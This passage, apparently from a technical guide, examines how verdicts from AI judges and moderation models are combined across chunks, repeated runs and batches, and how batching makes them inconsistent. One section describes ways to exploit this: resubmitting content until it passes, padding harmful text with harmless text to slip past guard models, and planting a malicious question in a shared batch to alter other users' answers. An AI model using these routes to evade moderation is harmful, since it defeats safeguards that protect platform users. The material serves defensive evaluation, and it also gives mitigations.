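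| A model writes the result | Varies | A summary | Whatever the model leaves out | In no fixed direction |

### Any, all and maximum

The "any" rule flags a document if at least one window is flagged. It keeps everything that a single window catches, but each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. If a model wrongly flags 2% of clean windows and its errors are independent, the rule flags 33% of clean 20-window documents (1 − 0.98²⁰). To flag only 2% of those documents, the model could flag only about one clean window in 1,000. Requiring two flags, as the early Bugbot did, would lower the document false-alarm rate from 33% to 6%, but the system would then miss a threat that appears in only one window.

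The windows of one document are rarely independent, because they share an author, a subject and a style. A crime novel may cause false alarms in several windows and a cookery book in none. This clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer documents. If each document has 20 windows and 2% of clean windows are flagged, the share of clean documents with a false alarm can be as low as 2%, when every window of an affected document is flagged, or as high as 40%, when no document has more than one flagged window.

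Overlapping chunks also give some passages a second chance to be flagged. With chunks of 1,000 words that share 200 with the next, the model reads about a quarter of the text twice. If it flags a certain passage with probability 0.3 on each reading, the "any" rule flags that passage 30% of the time when it is in one chunk and 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time when it is in an overlap. This 21-point difference comes entirely from where the chunk boundaries fall.

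That calculation assumes that the second reading is an independent draw with the same probability. But 0.3 could be an average across passages, with the model always flagging three in ten and never flagging the rest. In that case, a second reading leaves the rate at 30%. Real passages probably lie somewhere between these extremes.

The "all" rule makes the opposite errors. If a model flags a harmful comment nine times in ten, five independent verdicts will all be flags only 59% of the time. Missing the comment the other 41% of the time may be acceptable when a flag leads to automatic deletion. The rule makes little sense for chunks, since it would flag a letter only if every part of it were threatening.

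The wording of the question can turn one rule into the other. If the question is "Did the agent break a rule?", "any" returns yes when at least one window contains a violation. If it is "Did the agent follow the rules?", "any" returns yes when at least one window contains no violation, so the agent could pass despite violations in nine other windows. Software can introduce a similar error. Python's standard "all" function returns true for the answers "no" and "no", because it treats any non-empty text as true. The code that combines scorers in MLflow, an open-source platform for developing AI applications, converts such answers to true or false before combining them.

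Applying a cut-off to the maximum score gives the same decisions as the "any" rule. The maximum score itself rises with the number of windows, even if nothing else changes. If repeated scores for the same text are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of ten will typically be about 0.15 above their average. Long documents, which have more windows, would therefore look worse than short ones.

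### Majority and mean

A majority vote suits repeated verdicts on the same item, where most of the windows should be right. It gives the same result for 6–4 and 10–0, so users cannot tell a close case from a clear one. When an item is split into chunks that are judged separately, a majority vote is a poor way to find anything rare, such as a threat, because it would have to appear in more than half of the chunks.

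Splitting a document into chunks reduces dilution, but averaging the chunk scores brings it back. Even with two chunks, scores of 0.9 and 0.05 have a mean of 0.475, just below the cut-off. The mean of 0.135 in the example could also come from a mildly suspicious document with no threat in it, where each of the ten windows scored 0.135.

When combining repeated verdicts on one item, the mean improves on a majority vote by taking into account how far each score is from the cut-off. With scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, a majority vote does not flag the item, but the mean is 0.62. The mean gives a better result here only if the 0.95 carries real information and is not an outlier.

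### Last and first non-empty

Taking the last window's answer makes sense for questions about how something ended, such as whether an AI agent finished its task. For most other questions, this rule discards evidence simply because it came early.

Taking the first non-empty answer is a common rule when a model searches a long document for a fact one chunk at a time. Nautiyal and colleagues compared this rule with others on 500 questions from each of two datasets. A small model extracted an answer from each chunk or returned nothing, and every rule chose among the non-empty answers. The table shows how often each rule's choice exactly matched the reference answer.

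| Rule | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First non-empty answer | 22.4% | 45.4% |
| Last non-empty answer | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| Random non-empty answer | 18.8% | 43.8% |
| Answer closest in meaning to the question | 18.8% | 45.2% |
| Answer the model was most confident in | 20.8% | 47.4% |
| Best available answer, chosen with the reference | 25.6% | 56.2% |

None of the four methods that compare an answer's text with the question was significantly better than taking the first answer. The result held when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions. On the 70 NaturalQuestions examples where Haiku gave at least two answers, the first was right 40.0% of the time and the one closest in meaning to the question 22.9%.

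Nautiyal and colleagues attribute this to abstention. The small model returned nothing for 52% of the chunks on NaturalQuestions and 57% on TriviaQA, mostly where the answer was absent, so few wrong answers remained. Abstention can't explain why the first answer did better than the last, though, because both rules skip empty answers. The likelier reason is that these documents come from Wikipedia, where basic facts tend to be near the top. They reject that explanation because the rule also worked well on HotpotQA, where the relevant paragraph can be almost anywhere. But that test compares the first answer with methods that rank answers by content, so it shows that such ranking adds little, not that the first answer beats the last.

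The rule also depends on how readily the model returns nothing. A harm scorer always gives a number, so "first non-empty" always picks the first chunk's score. If the scorer returned nothing for harmless chunks, the rule would return the 0.9 in the example whichever chunk it came from. The rule can also fail on a contract with a later amendment, because the first date the model finds may no longer apply.

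### A model that writes the combined result

A model can also read the separate results and write a single one. This is the only rule in the table whose output can describe a disagreement, for example that one chunk in ten contains a possible threat. But the model can also treat the threat as an exception and leave it out.

The order of the separate results may affect the summary, as with Multi-Review. Confidence scores help only if they mean the same thing in every window, as with *LLM×MapReduce*.

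### The defaults in Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout is an open-source library for searching transcripts of AI agents' work. When a transcript is too long for the model's context window, Scout splits it into segments that fit within 80% of the window and asks the model the same question about each one. As of May 2026, Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, a page of the library's documentation, lists Scout's default rules for combining the answers. The last column applies these rules to the ten windows.

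| Type of answer | Default rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Any | Yes |
| Number | Mean | 0.135 |
| One label | Majority | "Harmless" |
| Several labels | Union | Every label that any window received |
| Structured record | Last | The last window's record |
| Text | A model | A written summary |

The same transcript can therefore look harmful or harmless depending on how the question is asked. A user who asks whether the agent did anything harmful gets a yes, while one who asks for a harm score gets 0.135.

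According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, Scout breaks a tie between labels by taking the last result. If a transcript fills two segments and they get different labels, the vote is always tied, so majority voting returns the last label. The default for structured records can also hide earlier results, such as the count of tool errors in one of the documentation's examples. If three segments contained 4, 7 and 0 errors, the default would return the last record, with a count of 0.

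"Any" is a sensible default for finding misconduct, but not for every yes-or-no question. Meridian Labs uses "Was the overall task completed successfully?" as an example of a question about an agent's main conversation. If that conversation were too long for one window, "any" would return yes if the agent announced success in an early segment, even if its work failed a test later. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) avoided this kind of error in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* when they used Scout to find agents that refused a task. They considered splitting the transcripts but kept them whole because a model may refuse at first and comply later.

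Users can choose another built-in rule or write their own, such as one that keeps the lowest score. Scout applies these rules only to the segments of one agent's conversation. If an agent delegates work to other agents and the user asks Scout to examine those too, Scout gives each agent a separate result, so differences between agents stay visible.

### How much nine votes are worth

People trust a majority of nine more than a single verdict because they expect random errors to cancel out. How far they do depends on whether the errors are independent. If *k* votes have equal variance and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k* times that of a single vote. For independent votes it would be 1/*k*. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes whose average would be equally precise:

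*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine votes with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent votes. More votes hardly help, since the result never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, on 1,000 items that had each been labelled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included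 many items on which people disagree and counted the most common human label as correct.

Strong models can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 between ten judges comparing pairs of chatbot responses. The judges were built from five small open-weight models, and together they were worth 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.41 independent votes.

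A panel with a higher effective number can still be less accurate. A majority of those three models was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models was worth 3.83 votes but was right only 91.5% of the time. The formula also assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. Hossain and colleagues found that if a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

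Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 response pairs, with ten votes on each pair, and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of responses. They found a significant preference in 79% of the samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

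These panels use different models, while a system that repeats a judgment in new windows usually uses a single model, so its errors may be even more correlated. If two runs each have an error rate *e* and the flip rate between them is *F*, the identity for shared errors implies a correlation of 1 − *F*/(2*e*(1 − *e*)). With 25% errors and a flip rate of 15%, both typical of the small models in *Judged in Company*, the correlation is 0.6. Fifteen verdicts from such a model would be worth 1.6 independent ones.

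### Voting over new orders

*BatchPrompt* (Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of judging a batch in several orders and taking the majority verdict. Lin and colleagues had observed that performance fell when a prompt contained several items, and that it depended strongly on the items' positions and order. If position causes the errors, judging each item in many positions should average them out. They expected the loss from batching to be inevitable, but later results do not support this for every model.

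Using the run where the five small models judged every batch in nine orders, Xie and Alanwar tested how well a majority vote stabilises decisions. They took the majority verdict for each item and counted how often it still differed between two sets of random batches.

| Orders per batch | Share of the original flips that remains | Flip rate of Qwen3-4B on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 13.3% |
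| 3 | 71–76% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 60–69% | 8.0% |
| 9 | 52–60% | 6.9% |

Doing nine times the work removed less than half of the flips, partly because a new order changes an item's slot and the sequence of its neighbours, but not which items those neighbours are. Under the threshold model, 4.5–8.9% of the items would still flip after an unlimited number of orders.

The other reason is that the number of flips is roughly proportional to the square root of the variance, so averaging nine scores divides the variance from order and slot by nine but the number of flips only by about three. A majority vote does worse because it counts a narrow decision the same as a clear one. Xie and Alanwar calculate that nine votes would leave 42–45% of the flips even if the neighbours' identity had no effect. In practice, averaging the model's probabilities instead of counting votes barely helped and still left 49–60%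 of the flips.

Voting can also cost more than batching saves. In the earlier example with 5,000 tokens of instructions, voting over nine orders uses 1,800 instruction tokens per item, while grading items one at a time with a cache uses the equivalent of 500.

### Scatter and shift

Voting over entirely new batches changes the neighbours as well, so with enough batches the majority settles on one decision. That decision may differ from the one that the model gives when it judges the item alone. Here are two comments that a model does not flag when it judges them alone:

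| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of batches in which the model flags it | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that one batch contradicts single-item grading | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that a majority of 3 does | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that a majority of 15 does | 0.4% | 99.6% |

For comment A, batching adds *scatter*. The usual decision is the same as when the model judges the comment alone, and a few batches deviate from it at random. Voting removes nearly all of these deviations. For comment B, batching causes a systematic *shift*, meaning that it changes the usual decision. Voting then makes the verdict more consistent but also makes it disagree with single-item grading more often.

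Real items include both kinds. Across the five models Xie and Alanwar tested on harm and grading, verdicts from a single random batch contradicted single-item grading on 10.9–19.8% of decisions. The majority verdict from fifteen batches did so on 8.4–17.8%. The average fell from 16.0% to 12.6%, so using fifteen batches instead of one removed about a fifth of the disagreement.

Part of a shift can be a general change in strictness, which a new cut-off would correct. Gemma-4 flags far fewer comments in batches than alone, and its majority of fifteen differed from single-item grading on 17.8% of the harm decisions. When Xie and Alanwar chose the cut-off so that batches produced as many flags as single-item grading, the disagreement fell to 8.9%. But the average over all models and both tasks fell only from 12.6% to 10.4%. Most of the shift therefore comes from particular items moving, some up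 and others down.

Grading an item alone gives it a context that does not change with its neighbours, but the verdict can still be wrong. When single-item grading disagreed with the majority of fifteen batches, the human label matched the majority more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task, with a high of 83%. After the correction for strictness, single-item grading differed from the majority of thirteen batches on 10.4% of decisions, about as often as one ordinary batch differed from the majority of thirteen others (11.0%).

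### Keeping the disagreement visible

A system can apply any of these rules and still store the verdict from every window. If it doesn't, nobody can later tell a 6–4 vote from a 10–0 one, or try another rule without running the judgments again. Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs, gives each result a single value but also stores the scan's events, which can include the model's replies, so a user may be able to recover the separate verdicts.

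Inspect AI, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can either combine judges' verdicts or keep them separate. When several models grade an answer, the default rule is majority, according to UK AISI's *inspect ai.scorer* page. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes an alternative called "collect", which keeps every judge's rating so that the framework can compute Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance.

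The *split rate*, the share of items whose verdicts were not unanimous, is a simpler number to publish. A report should give it alongside the number of verdicts per item, because more verdicts make a split more likely. An item the model flags nine times in ten has an 18% chance of a split with two independent verdicts, 27% with three and 41% with five. With three verdicts per item, the split rate is 1.5 times the flip rate, so a flip rate of 14% means 21% of items are split.

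When the model judges a letter in chunks, its verdicts often split without conflicting, because one chunk can contain a threat while the others do not. The split rate should then cover only passages that the model has judged more than once, such as those where chunks overlap. Even for these passages, different surrounding text can justify different verdicts.

Split items are good candidates for human review. Dubois and colleagues recommend rerunning the model, comparing different models and reviewing cases where the results conflict. At a split rate of 21%, a person would have to review 420 of 2,000 items, which may be too many for a large platform but not for a school grading one exam.

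Referring only split items to a reviewer would miss errors that the model repeats in every window. In Xie and Alanwar's harm and grading tasks, verdicts from three random batches agreed with one another but contradicted single-item grading on 3.5–10.2% of the items. The reviewer should therefore also see a random sample of unanimous items, and the system should judge some items alone for comparison. Dubois and colleagues advise keeping human raters unaware of the model's verdicts. A reviewer who sees that the model judged a comment harmless in nine windows out of ten may simply go along with the majority.

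## How the inconsistency can be exploited, and how it can be removed

If a verdict depends on what else is in the context window, people can exploit that by resubmitting an item until it passes, choosing the text around it, or using their own item to affect the verdicts on other people's items in the same prompt. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from tests, and some of the risk is only inferred.

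### Resubmitting until an item passes

Suppose a moderation system rejects a comment in 80% of the batches it could land in. If the author submits it five times and it lands in an independent batch each time, the probability that all five batches reject it is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, so it has a 67% chance of getting through at least once.

This calculation applies to a comment that is itself rejected 80% of the time, not to every comment in a system that rejects 80% of them. If the system always rejects 80 comments in 100 and always accepts the other 20, resubmission achieves nothing. What matters is how close each item is to the borderline:

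| Share of contexts that reject the item | Chance of passing at least once in five tries |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% |

When the request stays the same, most items are near the bottom of this table or are always accepted. In a pilot by Ayyagari, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times and gave the same verdict every time for 80% of the prompts. On the other ten prompts, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge, eight times per case, how honestly AI agents had reported incomplete work. The verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of 774 cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran the closed model Jev five times on a set of graded answers. Jev changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of them, always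 where its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

Changing the other items in a batch makes more items borderline. Across six batches, about a quarter to a half of the items in Xie and Alanwar's harm and grading tasks got mixed decisions, compared with 7–10% of the star ratings. Only a person whose item got mixed decisions could have gained from submitting it six times. This is an inference from the flip rates, since nobody in the experiment tried to get an item through.

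*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) makes a similar inference. When a model repeated a comparison of two chatbots, 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed. The paper lists safety review among the settings where this could matter, but tested none of them. The two chatbots were also almost equally good, so a decision about whether to flag a comment may change less often.

### Choosing what surrounds an item

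Someone who writes a long document controls all the text around a harmful passage, and tests have shown that guard models are more likely to miss such a passage when it is surrounded by more harmless text. A commenter, by contrast, usually can't choose which other comments are in the same batch.

Xie and Alanwar tested the effect of deliberately chosen neighbours by placing 144 comments that were borderline for Jev in batches of 16 with either harmless or harmful comments. The choice of neighbours changed decisions for Jev and four of the five small open-weight models. The fifth model, GLM-4, changed its probabilities but rarely reached the threshold for flagging. Chosen neighbours can therefore change a borderline verdict, but an outsider would also have to know in which direction the verdict would shift, and earlier experiments found shifts in both directions.

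The people who run a grader have more control than its users do. A researcher could try several random groupings of items into context windows and report only the one whose result they like best. Each grouping would be legitimate on its own, so readers could not detect the selection. Choosing and recording the grouping before the run would prevent this.

### Sharing a prompt with other people's items

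Yue and Yao (2025) found in *Efficient but Vulnerable* that one malicious question in a batch could change the answers to other people's questions in all seven models they tested. They then tried two defences.

The first was an instruction to treat every question independently. It reduced the attacks' average success rate from 70% to under 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 93% to 46% for GPT-4o, but only from 63% to 58% for Qwen2.5 7B. When the attacks also targeted this instruction, the rate for GPT-4o rose to 81%, while Claude's stayed below 2%.

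The second defence was a small classifier that reads the model's internal state after it has processed the batch. For two small open-weight models, it distinguished attacked batches from clean ones with 94–98% accuracy when trained on the same attacks, and 92–93% when the attacks were new to it. Yue and Yao suggest that a service could then process suspicious batches one question at a time. A false alarm would lose only the savings from batching, but some attacks would still go undetected. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

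Yue and Yao acknowledge that they did not test a deployed system with real users' questions, and the models they used are now old. Xie and Alanwar first noticed the effect of neighbouring items in a moderation system, but they describe ordinary batching with no attacker.

### One item per prompt

Judging each item in its own prompt stops the other items, and the item's position among them, from affecting its verdict. A malicious item can then affect only its own verdict. Separate prompts do not remove chance variation between identical requests or errors the model makes every time.

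The cost depends on how cheaply the model can reuse the instructions. *S* is the number of tokens in the instructions, *L* the number of tokens per item, *k* the batch size and *c* the price of cached tokens as a fraction of the normal price. Xie and Alanwar give the formulas for the last three rows below. The numbers are for 2,000 tokens of instructions, 100 tokens per item, batches of 25 and cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price.

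| Arrangement | Formula | Cost per item, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no cache | *S* + *L* | 2,100 |
| Alone, cached instructions | *cS* + *L* | 300 |
| Batch, no cache | *S*/*k* + *L* | 180 |
| Batch, cached instructions | *cS*/*k* + *L* | 108 |

With a cache, judging items in separate prompts costs 2.8 times as much as judging them in batches, but both costs can be small. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for cached tokens. Judging 100,000 items would cost about $3.00 in separate prompts and $1.08 in cached batches.

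Separate prompts with a cache are cheaper than uncached batches whenever *c* is less than 1/*k*. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, separate prompts are cheaper than batches of fewer than ten items. Cached tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 cost a fortieth of the normal price, so separate prompts cost the equivalent of 150 tokens per item, compared with 180 for an uncached batch of 25. OpenAI charges a tenth on most of its newer models and a twentieth on some, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

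The formulas leave out the model's output and the cost of first storing the instructions, which is typically 1.25 times the normal input price. They also assume that the cache works, which depends on several details:

- All the shared text has to come before the item. A prompt that lists the items first and then asks the question needs rearranging.
- The instructions have to be long enough. The minimum is 512 to 4,096 tokens on Anthropic's models and 1,024 on OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 on. With 400 tokens of instructions and no cache, an item costs 500 tokens alone and 116 in a batch of 25. OpenAI suggests adding useful examples to reach the minimum, which would reduce the cost of judging an item alone to about 202.
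- On Anthropic's service, stored text becomes available only when the first response starts. A program that sends 1,000 items at once may therefore pay full price for many of them, so it should send one and wait.
- Heavy traffic on OpenAI's service can send requests to machines that don't hold the stored text. Separate prompts make this more likely because they require 25 times as many requests as batches of 25.

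### Attention masks that keep items apart

Developers who run their own model can put many items in one request without letting them affect each other. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes how LinkedIn does this when it decides which qualifications a member's profile supports. Its earlier system put 20 qualifications in a prompt, and the model wrote a list of YES and NO answers. The new one puts hundreds of qualifications after a single copy of the profile and keeps them apart in three ways:

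1. An *attention mask* blocks the connections between items. When the model processes a qualification, it can use the profile and the earlier words of that qualification, but no other qualification.
2. Every item gets the same position numbers. If the profile takes up positions 0 to 743, each qualification starts at position 744, as though it came directly after the profile. Otherwise, the last of 200 qualifications would seem to be thousands of tokens away from the profile, and its slot could affect the verdict.
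3. The software reads the probabilities of YES and NO at the end of each item. The model writes no list, so there are no earlier verdicts to influence later ones.

Numbered labels would also have to go, since a label such as "c7" reveals an item's slot.

When LinkedIn reordered and regrouped the qualifications, at most 0.01% of the new method's labels changed, which the paper attributes to rounding. With the earlier method, 24.8% of labels changed when it had the least training data and 0.86% when it had the most. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed this advantage, because with 443,000 training examples the new method agreed with the reference labels 88.0% of the time and the earlier one 87.8%.

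The new system was also faster. With a limit of about one second per request, it produced 4,800 labels a second on each graphics processor, compared with 2,500 for the old system and about 90 when each request covered one qualification and no cache was used. The two systems also differed in software and prompt format, so the mask may not explain the whole gain.

*DuoLM* (2026) uses the same kind of mask and position numbers to score recommendations. Customers of a closed model cannot add such a mask. The mask is also unsuitable for tasks that require comparing items, such as finding duplicates.

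A mask also cannot stop items from affecting each other through the rules around the model. LinkedIn's system judges qualifications in rounds and stops if it accepts too few in one round, so whether it judges a later qualification still depends on how many earlier ones it accepted.

Developers who use neither a mask nor separate prompts can reduce flips with order-consistency training or voting, but neither method eliminates them. Small changes to the prompt are not a reliable substitute. In the study of Chinese comments, Xie and Alanwar removed the phrase "read in context" from the question and, separately, quoted the comment inside the question. The neighbours still affected the verdict both times.

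### Reusing the first verdict

A system can store its first verdict on an item and return it whenever the same item comes back. Smale and colleagues report that Bugbot skips changes it has already reviewed. Resubmitting identical code therefore gains nothing, but any edit leads to a new review.

The operator should reuse a stored verdict only for the same item in the same relevant context. The operator should discard stored verdicts after changing the model, the instructions or the threshold, since the new system might decide differently.

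Social media companies already reuse decisions about images. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes Meta's *media matching banks* in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Meta converts an image into a string of data called a *hash*, stores the hash in a bank, and checks other images on its platforms against it. Depending on the bank, Meta deletes a matching image, adds a warning, or leaves it alone because reviewers have found it harmless.

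In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which officers beat a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because a human reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of images associated with criminal organisations. Meta also removed identical posts by other users because they matched the image in the bank. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 succeeded, but the image stayed in the bank, so it could still trigger removals.

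The user in this case appealed, but according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the second review upheld the removal under a different policy, on violence and incitement. So human reviewers reached different verdicts on the same image. Meta restored the post only after the Board took up the case.

Meta had two safeguards against such mistakes. Two reviewers normally have to agree before an image enters this kind of bank, and a high rate of successful appeals triggers an alert. Meta's engineers received the alert around the time of the removal, but the image was still in the bank a month later.

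That case did not involve a language model, but the same thing can happen with any stored verdict. Suppose a model wrongly rejects a harmless image 10% of the time, and 1,000 people post it. If the model judges each copy independently, it will reject about 100 of them. If it reuses the first verdict, there is a 90% chance that it rejects none and a 10% chance that it rejects all 1,000. The expected number of errors is the same, but reuse can repeat one mistake across every copy. Similarly, a harmful image that passes the first time will keep passing.

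An error can also spread between companies. The digital-rights group CDT (2022) notes that Meta takes part in a shared hash database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. It was unclear whether the bank in the cartoon case included hashes from that database.

A verdict that will apply to many copies therefore deserves more care than a verdict on a single post. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess banked content when many appeals succeed, set a time limit for corrections, and publish error rates for each policy.

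### Limits on resubmission and appeals

A system that accepts an item as soon as one attempt succeeds applies the "any" rule in the submitter's favour. Limiting attempts reduces this advantage. The comment with an 80% rejection rate gets through 67% of the time with five attempts, but 36% of the time with two. The limit also hurts people whose harmless comments the system rejected, and it works only if the system detects resubmitted items.

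Another option is to count the earlier rejections. If the comment had to pass in at least three of five independent batches, it would get through only 6% of the time. Counting is less useful when the model rejects a harmless comment in most batches, since more verdicts from the same model would confirm the mistake.

An appeal should therefore use a different procedure, such as human review, rather than put the item in another batch. If the appeal succeeds, the system should also correct the stored verdict. Meta did not do this in the cartoon case, so other people with the same image had to appeal separately.

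### A test that any operator can run

An operator can find out how much batching affects a system without any human labels. The test uses a random sample of real items, the system's normal model and a fixed decision threshold:

1. Put the items into random batches and judge them.
2. Put the same items into new random batches and judge them again.
3. Judge each item alone.
4. Repeat step 1 with the same batches and a trivial change to the wording of the instruction.

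The operator then calculates the flip rate between step 1 and each of the other three. Xie and Alanwar's experiments include all these comparisons:

| Model and task | New random batches | Reworded instruction | Judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, harm | 13.3% | 4.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-4, harm | 13.0% | 4.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-4, star ratings | 2.9% | 1.4% | 4.8% |

In the first two rows, new batches change about three times as many decisions as a new wording. Gemma-4's batched harm decisions differ more from its single-item decisions than from its decisions in another batch. This suggests a systematic shift, which voting would not fix. The operator can check for such a shift by counting how many decisions change in each direction. The low rates of change for star ratings suggest that batching may be acceptable there, depending on how serious a wrong decision would be.

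Five hundred items are enough to detect differences as large as those in the first two rows. At a flip rate of 13%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because items share prompts. With batches of 25, the test takes 60 batch requests and 500 single-item requests. At the token counts and Haiku 5.5 prices above, the input would cost about three cents.

The operator should also record the exact model version, because a name such as "jev-latest" can refer to a different model the next time someone runs the test.
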